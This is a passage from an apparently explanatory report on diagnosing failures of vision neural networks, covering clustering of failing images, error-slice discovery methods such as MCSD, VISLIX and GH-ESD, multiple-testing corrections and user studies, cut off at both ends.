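The average purity is (100 + 90 + 75 + 100) / 4 = 91.25%, but the coverage is only 2 / 4 = 50%. No cluster is at least 90% masked images, and the one noisy image is in a cluster of dark ones. Purity can therefore be high even when the clustering misses causes. Purity also excludes images that DBSCAN leaves out of every cluster. If DBSCAN left out 30 more noisy images, the average purity would still be 91.25%.

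### What raised and lowered the scores

The table shows nine of the 99 pipelines, with scores averaged over the six networks.

| Feature vectors | Shortening | Clustering | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Inception-V3 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 90.7% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | PCA | DBSCAN | 87.7% | 54.6% |
| VGG-16 | None | DBSCAN | 87.5% | 65.8% |
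| VGG-16 | UMAP | K-means | 91.0% | 82.1% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | UMAP | DBSCAN | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| HUDD heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 63.1% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder | UMAP | DBSCAN | 62.9% | 54.6% |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN. This pipeline missed only one of the 29 planted causes. The miss was in the back-seat network, where purity was also lowest, at 79.7%. The back-seat images come from ten vehicles, whose differing interiors may have interfered with the clustering. The researchers chose the pipeline as the best of 99 on the same images, so its scores are probably slightly too high. However, UMAP and DBSCAN reached at least 90% coverage with all four ImageNet networks without fine-tuning, so the evidence for that combination is stronger than the evidence for VGG-16.

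SAFE uses VGG-16, PCA and DBSCAN, and in this comparison that combination covered 54.6% of the planted causes. The researchers reduced the vectors to 10 dimensions here, fewer than in SAFE itself (256 according to their original study, 100 according to this one), so this is not exactly SAFE's own score. Still, anyone who uses SAFE as first published has good reason to try UMAP in place of PCA.

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) reduces each feature vector to two numbers, which makes every image a point on a plane. It first connects each image to its neighbours. In the standard formula, the connection from image *i* to image *j* has the weight

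*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(−max(0, *d*ᵢⱼ − *ρ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two feature vectors, *ρ*ᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, and *σ*ᵢ is a scale that UMAP sets separately for each image. UMAP then moves the points around the plane until strongly connected images lie close together.

UMAP evens out differences in density because it gives each image its own scale. If an image has neighbours at distances 2 and 3 and a scale of 1, the weights are 1 and 0.37. An isolated image with neighbours at distances 20 and 30 and a scale of 10 gets the same weights, so UMAP places both images about equally close to their neighbours on the plane. This probably helps DBSCAN, which applies a single distance, epsilon, to the whole set. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the improvement to better separation between clusters.

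After the density is evened out, an unusual failure may no longer look isolated. The researchers justify the reduction to two numbers by reporting that the Silhouette index for the head-position failures was similar with and without it. However, the clusters may not have contained the same images.

Fine-tuning did the most harm. The researchers replaced the last layer of each ImageNet network with one for the task's own classes, froze the early layers, and retrained the rest on the test set. They left out the planted failures because an engineer cannot train on causes nobody has foreseen. The retrained network learned to tell a head turned left from a head turned right, but nothing in its training required it to keep the features that distinguish a blurred image from a noisy one.

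Sorting images by class was especially damaging in this experiment. For the classification networks, each planted cause had the same number of images from every class, so sorting by class spread each cause evenly over the clusters. For head position, fine-tuned VGG-16 with K-means scored a purity of 15.8%. Random sorting would score about 11%, or slightly more in small clusters, because there were eight planted causes and one equally large group of natural failures.

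### Rare causes

In the main experiment, each planted cause for a network had the same number of images. Attaoui and colleagues then created ten new sets of failures per network, with a random number of images for each cause, and tested the eight best pipelines on them. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failing images, the median share.

The recommended pipeline covered 100% of the frequent causes and 85% of the infrequent ones. ResNet-50 with UMAP and K-means covered 77% and 34%, respectively. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it spreads the images of a rare cause over the clusters of common ones.

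A cause behind 15% of all failures is not rare, so the results for causes with smaller shares are more informative. For shares between 5% and 20%, the recommended pipeline still covered more than 90% of the causes. Below 5%, Inception-V3 with UMAP and DBSCAN did best, but no pipeline did well.

It is unclear whether the problem was the small share of images or the small number. Every planted cause below the 5% mark had at most 18 images, and some had only two. A cause behind 2% of 10,000 failures would have 200, which might well be enough to form a cluster. If the small number was the problem, engineers can find rarer causes by collecting more failures. The experiment does not test this, because none of its sets had more than about 400 images.

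### More clusters than causes

The recommended pipeline produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered, or about six per cause. For the head-position network, it produced 77 clusters for eight causes. K-means on unshortened VGG-16 vectors produced only 19 clusters but covered just 17 of the 29 causes.

Attaoui and colleagues consider the surplus acceptable and estimate that the recommended pipeline saves 91% of the inspection work. They assume that inspecting a cluster, shown as an animation, takes no longer than inspecting a single image. If the engineer instead looks at five images in each of the 174 clusters, that is up to 870 of the 1,990 planted images, and the saving falls to about 56%. The researchers counted only clusters that captured planted causes, so the engineer would also have to inspect the clusters of natural failures. The engineer must then work out which clusters have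 the same cause, which the researchers could look up in this experiment.

The surplus matters more when researchers use the number of clusters to measure how many faults a test set has exposed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) does this and calls the result an approximation. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) likewise treats each cluster of misclassified images as a distinct fault, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues estimate faults by clustering VGG-16 features with HDBSCAN. With the recommended pipeline, this method would have counted 174 faults when only 28 causes were planted. HDBSCAN may instead undercount faults, as it covered only 41% of the planted causes when Attaoui and colleagues combined it with VGG-16 and UMAP.

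The recommended pipeline produced two clusters per covered cause for the back-seat network and almost ten for the head-position network. Because the inflation varies this much, cluster counts are unreliable for comparing the number of causes between networks. Comparing two test sets for the same network is safer, but it still requires that different causes split into similar numbers of clusters.

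### Natural failures and heatmaps

Most natural causes are harder to recognise than planted ones. Every blurred image in the experiment has the same 30-pixel blur and every dark image the same brightness factor, whereas blur from a real camera ranges from slight to severe. This uniformity makes clustering by appearance easier, so high purity mainly shows that a pipeline can separate visibly different alterations. The researchers know that the alterations caused the failures only because they compared each image before and after altering it, which an engineer cannot do with natural failures.

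Attaoui and colleagues also tested the pipelines on natural failures of the networks for gaze direction, eye openness and head position. As in their SAFE study, they treated a list of unsafe simulator settings as the presumed causes and labelled each failing image with the settings it was close to. They also relaxed the coverage rule, so that a cluster covered the cause with the largest share of its images, even if that share was below 90%. Under this rule, the recommended pipeline reached 100% coverage and 87% purity.

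These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers kept only the 865 of 1,580 head-position failures that were close to a listed setting, and those they left out may include the hardest to explain. Of the 283 eye-openness failures they kept, 279 had the same presumed cause, an unrealistic pupil position, so almost any cluster of those images would be about 99% pure. Putting all of each network's failures into a single cluster would give an average purity of about 55%, roughly what the fine-tuned pipelines with UMAP and DBSCAN scored.

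The counts also help to explain why neither program captured the vertical head angle of −88° in the earlier comparison of SAFE and HUDD. Attaoui and colleagues report that no failing image was close to that angle, so there was probably no cluster near it for either program to find.

White-box access made a modest difference on natural failures. HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN had the highest purity of any pipeline, at 92%, which is five percentage points above the recommended black-box pipeline. Their coverage was 91%, nine points below it. The three networks had only nine, two and seven causes with any failing images, so the gap in coverage is about two causes. The researchers report no statistical test for either difference. They prefer the black-box pipeline because finding every cause matters more to them than slightly purer clusters.

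Heatmaps seemed to do much worse on planted causes, with 63.1% purity and 76.7% coverage. Attaoui and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap mainly shows which pixels influenced the output. If one blurred face has a shadow on the mouth and another has a shadow on the eyes, their heatmaps may differ even though blur caused both failures. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean the experiment put heatmaps at a disadvantage, since 24 of the 29 planted causes affect the whole image.

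However, the published scores conflict. In the detailed results, the heatmap pipeline's purity on planted causes averages 65.5% across the networks for gaze direction, eye openness and head position. In a summary table in the same paper, the figure for these three networks is 99%, with no explanation of the difference. Until someone reruns the analysis with the published data, it is uncertain whether heatmaps do poorly on causes such as blur.

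### Errors in the encoder and errors in the head

HUDD uses a network's internals only to group failures, but other methods use them to find which part of the network went wrong. Inputs and outputs alone are not enough to determine this. For example, when a network gives the wrong output for a dark image, it may have failed to extract the relevant information, or it may have extracted it but used it incorrectly.

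*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) tried to tell these possibilities apart. It divided the network ResNet18 into an encoder, which turns an image into 512 numbers, and a head, which uses those numbers to pick one of ten classes, such as truck, ship or frog. As a reference it used CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. CLIP also represents each image by 512 numbers, and can classify it by finding the class whose caption has the most similar numbers.

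The researchers fitted a map from ResNet18's numbers *z* to CLIP's numbers:

*r*(*z*) = *Mz* + *d*.

They chose the matrix *M* and the vector *d* to minimise the average squared difference between *r*(*z*) and the numbers that CLIP computes from the same image. For each image that ResNet18 misclassified, they then used CLIP to classify the translated numbers. If CLIP predicted the correct class, the encoder had apparently preserved the necessary information, and the researchers attributed the error to the head. Otherwise, they attributed it to the encoder. For one picture of a ship, CLIP predicted "frog" from the translated numbers, which indicates an encoder error. For another, CLIP correctly predicted "ship" while ResNet18 predicted "dog", which indicates a head error.

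ResNet18 misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly from the original images, so the researchers could use it as a reference for those. They attributed 61 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. Developers can address head errors by retraining the head alone, which here is a single layer with about 5,000 weights. Fixing an encoder error requires changing the much larger part of the network that extracts the features, and then the head as well.

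Hu and colleagues tested the method by planting faults, randomising some of the network's weights. When they damaged neurons throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one block of layers within the encoder, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head. The method therefore works for widespread damage but can misattribute errors when the fault is more local.

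The split between 61 and 84 also depends on the quality of the map, which explains about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers. If the map loses information that the encoder preserved, a head error will look like an encoder error. CLIP's own accuracy fell to 14.8% when the researchers changed the brightness of the images, so this version would be a poor reference for failures in the dark. The study covers one network and one set of photographs, with no driver-monitoring images.

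### Information that a model encodes but does not use

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar distinction in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. In the paper's example, a model is shown a red traffic light and answers that it is green. Either the model never encoded the colour, or it encoded the colour but did not use it in its answer. The study tested two openly available models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph.

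To detect encoded information, the researchers built a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal values as input. The model represents an image as a series of patches, and at each layer a patch's values can be converted into a ranking of every word in the model's vocabulary. If the question is about a yellow car, the probe compares the rank of "yellow" with the ranks of the other colours in the patches that show the car, then combines the results from all layers to determine whether the model has encoded the colour. A second probe checks whether the model has located the car. If both probes are positive but the answer is wrong, the researchers count the error as encoded but unused.

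By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were encoded but unused. Since the probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the part of the image that shows the object and ran the probes again. If *μ* is the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the information, then

*μ* ≥ 1 − P(no evidence found) / P(no evidence found after adding noise),

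where both probabilities refer to the images that the model originally got wrong. For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that this rose to about 69% after the noise, since 1 − 0.156 / 0.69 is roughly 0.775. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The bound assumes that when the information is truly missing, the probes report it missing at least as often as they do for the noisy images. Nobody can check this directly. The assumption could fail if a probe relies on associations. For example, the patches that show a fire engine might rank "red" highly because fire engines are usually red, even if the model had not encoded this one's colour. The noise would remove that association too, so the probes would report the colour missing more often in the noisy images than in images where the information was truly absent, and the bound would be too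 high.

The researchers therefore also intervened in the models by increasing the attention from the question's words to the image patches showing the object, which gave those patches more influence on the answer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found the information and 12% of the others. The difference supports the idea that the two groups have different sources. However, most of the errors remained, and about 5% of previously correct answers became wrong. The intervention also requires someone to mark the object's position in advance, which a car's perception system could not rely on while driving.

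## Comparing failures with successes to find conditions that raise the error rate

Clustering the failing images shows which conditions are common among failures, but a condition may be common there only because it is common throughout the test set. Suppose a network is tested on 10,000 street images and fails on 100, 60 of which show daylight. An engineer who inspects only the failures may suspect that daylight is the problem.

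| Lighting | Images | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 8,000 | 60 | 0.75% |
| Night | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The network fails 2.7 times as often at night. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the error rates (about 0.6% to 1.0% by day and 1.5% to 2.7% at night) do not overlap. The engineers now know to investigate night images, but darkness itself may not be the cause. Night images could differ from day images in other ways, just as images of turned heads tend to contain shadows.

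The comparison requires knowing the lighting in all 10,000 images, including the 9,900 successes. Most test sets don't record lighting, and nobody can list every condition that might matter. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search the whole test set for groups of images with a high failure rate.

### What counts as an error slice

An error slice is a coherent subset of the data on which the network's error rate is markedly above its average. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the search formally. Let *f* be the network and ℓ its loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output. A slicing function *g* takes an image *x* with its label *y* and returns 1 if the image belongs to the slice. The slice must satisfy

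E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) | *g*(*x*, *y*) = 1] > E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)] + ε,

and its images should be as coherent as possible. In the example, the average loss is 1%. With ε set to half a percentage point, the night images form an error slice. With ε at 1.5 points they do not, so the result depends on a margin that the engineers choose.

The search would be trivial if the sets of images did not have to be coherent. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the set of all failing images has the highest possible error rate, but that an engineer learns nothing new from it. Coherence is much harder to define than the error rate, and the methods differ mainly in how they measure it.

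Two methods from 2022, Spotlight and Domino, are still standard comparisons. Spotlight looks for dense regions of high loss among the activations of the network's final layers, so it needs white-box access, and a person has to work out what the images in a region share. Domino represents the images with CLIP, groups those with similar features and mistakes, and retrieves a text that matches each group. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran both on a network that had to recognise a person in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits. Domino's top slice contained 64% of the network's failures. One condition can hardly explain so many, so the slice was probably too broad to be useful. Spotlight's top slice was smaller, and the network failed on 92% of it, but the researchers could not tell from sample images what set the slice apart.

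### Searching a graph of similar images

Yu and colleagues' own method, MCSD, treats coherence as a quantity to maximise. It needs only the images, the labels and the network's losses. MCSD first computes a CLIP feature vector for each image and links the image to its *k* nearest neighbours, setting *q*ᵢⱼ to 1 if image *j* is a neighbour of image *i* and to 0 otherwise. It then gives each image a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that maximise

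Σᵢ *w*ᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ.

The first term rewards images with a high loss, and the second rewards groups of linked images. The number λ sets the balance between them. The weights can add up to at most a fraction α of the number of images. The images with the highest weights become the slice.

MCSD measures coherence by "manifold compactness", the average number of links from an image in the slice to others in the slice. If each image has six of its nearest neighbours in the slice, the compactness is 6. A correctly handled image can enter the slice if enough of its neighbours are there, which would be impossible if MCSD used only failures. But the first term favours failures, so the failure rate in the slice will usually be higher than the rate among all similar images.

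Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on dcbench, a benchmark of 886 trained networks whose weak slices are known. These slices come from an artificial correlation between two attributes, from rare kinds of object, or from wrong labels. The table gives precision@10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the known slice.

| Method | Correlation | Rare objects | Wrong labels |
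|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

MCSD did best on every type, though on average four to five of its ten top-ranked images were outside the known slice. It also had the highest compactness, but this is weak evidence of quality because MCSD maximises almost the same quantity.

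The researchers then applied MCSD to a pedestrian detector on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The detector's average precision, a standard score that falls with missed objects and false detections, was 71.4% for pedestrians overall and 53.8% in the slice. Sample images from the slice all showed night scenes. Poor light is a plausible reason for the lower score, but BDD100K contains many night scenes, and MCSD selects images partly for their high loss. The detector's score on all the night images would be a better test, just as the 2,000 night images in the example mattered more than the 40 failures.

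The same difficulty arises with CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. MCSD found a slice of ill patients for whom a network's accuracy was 31.5%, compared with 45.5% for all ill patients. The X-rays sampled from this slice were all frontal views, but so are most X-rays in CheXpert. For healthy patients, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 63.3% in a slice whose samples were all left lateral views. Lateral views are a minority in CheXpert, so the view is a more promising explanation for this drop.

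MCSD also returns a slice of the chosen size even when the network has no systematic weakness, so engineers have to check separately whether the errors in the slice reflect such a weakness or are due to chance.

### Slices of objects instead of images

An object detector makes many decisions about each image. If it finds nine pedestrians and misses a tenth, a method that labels whole images must call the image a failure or a success, and either label loses information.

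Suppose a detector misses 20% of partly hidden pedestrians and 2% of the others. Each image shows ten pedestrians, at most one of them partly hidden. If the misses are independent, the detector misses at least one pedestrian in 33% of the images with a partly hidden pedestrian and in 18% of the rest. The error rate differs tenfold between the two kinds of pedestrian but less than twofold between the two kinds of image. Comparing feature vectors of whole images can also obscure the difference, because they mostly reflect the street rather than the missed pedestrian.

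*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) builds slices from individual detections. It separates correct detections, false detections (the detector reports a car where there is none) and missed objects. For each one, it crops the object and a region twice its size to include the surroundings. The image encoder of BLIP-2, a pre-trained vision-language model, turns both crops into feature vectors, which VISLIX joins into one. VISLIX then shortens the joined vectors with UMAP and clusters the false detections and missed objects with HDBSCAN.

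Up to this point, VISLIX resembles methods that cluster only failures, but it then adds successes. For each cluster, it calculates the average distance from a failure to its nearest neighbour in the cluster. It adds a correct detection to the slice if the detection is closer than this average to any failure in the cluster. VISLIX can then calculate the slice's precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds).

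This rule probably makes slices look worse than they are. Some failures in a cluster, often around half, are farther than average from their nearest neighbour. If the correct detections are spread out in the same way, the rule leaves out a similar share of them. A slice with 100 false detections and 100 equally similar correct ones has a true precision of 50%, but if the rule includes only half of the correct ones, the calculated precision is 33%.

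Yan and colleagues asked six experts in driver assistance to try VISLIX on detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. Among the 13 slices for the car detector, one showed airports and another showed motorcycles, with a precision of only 12% on the motorcycle slice. Some experts traced errors to the labels rather than the detector, for example when the detector found a real car that the labeller had missed. Engineers who treated a slice of such errors as a weakness of the network would look for the cause in the wrong place.

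One expert using VISLIX wondered whether snow made cars harder to detect and searched for snowy scenes. The resulting slice had 5 false detections and 8 missed cars, with a precision of 38% and a recall of 27%, which implies only 3 correct detections. The expert concluded that snow-covered cars and low visibility can affect the detector. However, the search covered only failures, and VISLIX then added successes that looked similar to those failures. Snowy scenes in which the detector found every car could be missing, so the failure rate in snow can't be calculated from the slice.

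### Starting from a named condition

Other methods start with a condition and measure the failure rate when it holds. Gannamaneni and colleagues start from the operational design domain, which describes the circumstances a system is meant to work in. For pedestrians, they list properties such as age, clothing colour and how much of the body is hidden. If the dataset does not record a property, they use CLIP to label each pedestrian for it. A search program then calculates the failure rate for every property and every pair of properties.

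CLIP's labels are often wrong, which makes the differences between groups look smaller. Let *p* be the share of CLIP's "night" labels that are right and *r* the share of its "day" labels that are right. If the failure rates under these labels are *e*(night) and *e*(day), the corrected rate for night is

[*r* · *e*(night) − (1 − *p*) · *e*(day)] / (*p* + *r* − 1).

In the earlier example, suppose *p* is 70% and *r* is 95%. The failure rates under CLIP's labels would be 1.625% for night and 0.8125% for day. The formula gives (0.95 × 1.625 − 0.3 × 0.8125) / 0.65 = 2%, the true rate. The formula works only if CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the network's failures. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that they are sometimes related. For example, a very dark image could easily mislead both.

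The researchers checked the correction on the CelebA portraits, whose true attributes people had recorded. For women wearing hats, the failure rate was 38% under CLIP's labels and 61% after correction, while the true rate was 69%. The correction overestimated the rate for people with hats and no beard, giving 69% when the true rate was 51%. The researchers consider an overestimate safer than an underestimate, although it can lead engineers to investigate minor problems.

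They then tested networks on two driving datasets and one railway dataset, leaving out small pedestrians because size would have dominated the results. On BDD100K, the detector missed 22% of pedestrians in its worst slice, compared with about 6% overall. On Cityscapes, it missed 10% in the worst slice and 1.5% overall. Hidden bodies, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak slices. For the railway network, the published failure rate in the worst slice is 100%. The other figures imply that the formula gave about 110%, which the researchers presumably capped, so the correction was too large there.

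A fixed list of properties cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought of. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose conditions, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". The model draws some of these from its general knowledge of what makes a task difficult. For others, a vision-language model first describes objects in the dataset, and the language model turns recurring features into conditions.

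The vision-language model then looks at each object and answers whether the condition holds. Its internal scores for "yes" and "no", *z*(yes) and *z*(no), give a matching score between 0 and 1:

*c* = exp(*z*(yes)) / [exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no))].

If a condition makes the detector fail, the error rate should rise with this score. GH-ESD keeps the objects that score above 0.5, sorts them by score and moves a window along the list. In each window, it fits a line to the errors as a function of score. It accepts the condition if the steepest of these slopes exceeds 0.2. This test rejected "very distant cars", whose errors showed no consistent trend, and accepted dumpsters that look like trucks.

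Because the method takes the steepest slope, noise can easily exceed the threshold. For example, if a window contains five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94 and two are failures, the slope is positive in 40% of the possible orders of failures and successes. Every positive slope is at least 10, far above the threshold. Larger windows reduce the problem. The researchers also tried a rank correlation test, which requires a statistically significant association, and it did about equally well. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slopes.

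To evaluate such methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 public images, including street scenes and faces. They pooled the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation network, which marks the outline of each object. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 42 conditions, half of them for detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual objects to the conditions.

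On the detection part, GH-ESD's precision@10 was 73%, compared with 63% for HiBug2, the strongest alternative. HiBug2 describes objects with separate tags and searches combinations of them. A phrase such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" expresses a relation that the tags "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" do not. GH-ESD was better at finding the conditions behind missed objects (79%) than those behind false detections (64%). Its score was 62% with only the conditions from general knowledge and 21% with only those from the dataset. GH-ESD may therefore perform worse in specialised fields, such as surgery, where a language model's general knowledge covers less of what makes images difficult.

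Zhang and colleagues also compared object-level and image-level analysis for faces partly hidden by objects. GH-ESD's precision@10 was 80% with individual faces and 60% with whole images. This supports the argument for object-level slices, but the comparison covers only one condition, and the difference is two images in ten.

Real test sets are harder than GESD, because the researchers replaced the network's output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined conditions. This removed unexplained failures that could mislead a search. They also report that 74% of GH-ESD's 102 slices matched an expert condition, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the language model that proposed GH-ESD's conditions, also judged the matches, so the results may be biased towards its own style of description.

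As of 2026, engineers still need to choose conditions they can measure. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a proposal for testing automated driving, researchers asked GPT-5.5 Thinking for safety-relevant slices and then reviewed the list by hand. They dropped a slice about interactions at crosswalks because their simple image statistics and detector outputs could not identify it reliably. Researchers can therefore exclude an important condition before anyone calculates its failure rate.

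*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate labelling models by using networks that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive their answer from those concepts. It changes one predicted concept at a time, measures how much the answer shifts, and clusters the failures by the most influential concepts. The descriptions are therefore based on the network's own computation, but the method requires white-box access to a network built this way. Like HUDD and SAFE, it also uses only failures in the clustering.

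### Bad slices that arise by chance

A method that searches thousands of slices will find some with many failures even if the network has no systematic weakness. Suppose a network fails at random on 1% of images, and a program examines 3,666 slices, the number HiBug2 produced, with 100 images in each. The slices will average one failure each, but about a dozen will have five or more. An engineer who sees only those dozen could probably find something that the images in each have in common.

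The usual significance threshold of 5% does not prevent this. If no slice is truly worse than average, the chance that at least one of *m* independent tests gives a false discovery is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*m*.

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the result as more than 64% for 20 tests and more than 99% for 100. Even a modest search can exceed 100 tests, since nine yes-or-no properties, taken singly or in pairs, define 162 slices.

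Engineers can correct the threshold in two main ways. They can limit the chance of any false discovery, most simply by dividing 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). Or they can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported slices that are false. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) recommends the first approach when false discoveries are intolerable and describes the second as common in exploratory work. A search for triggering conditions is closer to exploratory work, since a false lead takes some investigation to rule out, while a missed condition may remain in the vehicle.

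The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is at most 0.05 × *k* / *m*, where *k* is its position in the list. It accepts the slice with that p-value and all slices earlier in the list. With 100 slices, the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.005, compared with 0.0005 under Bonferroni. Slices often overlap, as "night" and "night with rain" do, so their tests are not independent. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows for any kind of dependence and lowers the threshold in this example to about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues report that GH-ESD's rank correlation test remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

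Engineers who do not know in advance how many slices they will test can use alpha-investing, as Slice Finder does in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018). The method starts with an allowance for false discoveries, uses some of it on each test and adds some back after each discovery.

Corrections for multiple testing work best together with held-out data. A slice selected for its many failures will have a high error rate on the images used to select it, so engineers should test it on others. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) does this for tables of personal and financial records, searching for weak subgroups in one part of the data and testing them on another. For each subgroup, it draws 1,000 random sets with the same size and class balance, and counts those on which the model performs at least as badly. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

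A plain search for subgroups in which the model was worst at ranking positive cases above negative ones gave almost entirely unreliable results. Across five datasets, only 1 of the 25 top subgroups passed the test. These subgroups averaged between 22 and 29 records, just above the required minimum of 20. When Siegl and colleagues changed the search to favour larger and more balanced subgroups, 99 of the top 100 passed on the largest dataset, but none of 41 passed on the smallest, which had 690 records. These datasets were tables, but small subgroups of images are just as vulnerable to chance.

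In the opening example, the difference in failure rate between day and night images would remain significant after any of these corrections. Its p-value is about 0.0000005, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000014 for 3,666 slices. A slice of 100 images with two failures has the same 2% failure rate as the night images, but a random selection of 100 images would have two or more failures about 26% of the time. Rare conditions are therefore the hardest to confirm, and setting images aside for testing leaves even fewer examples of them. For video, engineers should also keep all frames from a recording in the same part of the data split, or a chance finding will seem to be confirmed by the test.

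### What people conclude from a slice

A real error slice helps only if someone describes it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this. They trained a ResNet-18 network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and used Domino and PlaneSpot to find slices in which it overlooked airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. As a baseline, they made groups of randomly chosen failures.

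Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 images and, for each group, described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected images that matched each description, whether or not the network had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

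| Images shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% |
| Domino slices | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random failures was statistically significant. Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were still wrong. The true share may be higher, because the researchers took the matching images from the same set that the programs had searched, and some of the failures that inspired a description may have been counted as evidence for it.

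Descriptions that fitted a slice better were not more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs pick out the failures within a group, even when the network handles the rest of the group well. For example, a slice might contain 20 failing pictures of trains in snow while the network recognises 200 others. The questionnaire on SAFE, in which students named what failing images had in common, therefore covered only the first half of the task.

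The three students who described each slice also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones. An analysis by a single engineer could therefore depend heavily on which engineer does it. If several engineers write descriptions independently, they can test each one against the data.

The participants were students looking at everyday objects, and safety engineers who know their system might do better. There is less evidence on this than the number of user studies suggests, because many measure users' opinions rather than how often their conclusions are right. For example, all four practitioners in the *HiBug2* (2025) user study preferred HiBug2 to its predecessor on every criterion, and Yan and colleagues' six experts liked VISLIX.

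Several of Johnson and colleagues' participants asked to see more images than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve others to test a description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a retrieval tool that takes a written condition and tries to find every example that meets it, including those the model handled correctly. Johnson and colleagues also suggest showing users images that contradict their description, such as snowy pictures in which the network found the train if the description is that it misses trains in snow.

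## Turning a group of failures into a written condition

Suppose an engineer has a cluster of 30 photographs in which a network misread the driver's head position, and most show a strongly turned head in slanting light. The engineer cannot tell from the photographs whether a head turned by 55 degrees belongs to the same problem, or how often the problem will occur on the road. The engineer needs a statement such as "head turned by more than 60 degrees with a lighting angle above 45 degrees" for the safety file, where the company records a system's hazards and the evidence that it has dealt with them. Colleagues can then estimate how often that condition occurs in real driving and test whether the next version of the network still fails under it.

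Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, which presents the program SEDE. They point out that someone looking through a cluster might notice the turned heads and miss the lighting.

### From photographs to simulator settings

SEDE is meant for networks that engineers train largely on simulated images, then fine-tune and test on real photographs. Photographs don't record details such as where the lamp was, so a program cannot look up what the failing ones share. SEDE instead searches for simulated images that resemble the failing photographs, because the simulator's settings for each image are known.

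The program starts from a HUDD cluster of failing photographs and runs three searches using genetic algorithms. Each search maintains a set of 25 simulated images. It combines and randomly alters the settings of existing images, generates images from the new settings, and keeps the best.

The search called PaiR (Pairwise Replacement) looks for varied images that belong to the cluster. It compares the heatmap of each simulated image *i* with that of the cluster's most central photograph. Let *D*(*i*) be the distance between the two, divided by the distance from the central photograph to the farthest one in the cluster. PaiR tries to minimise

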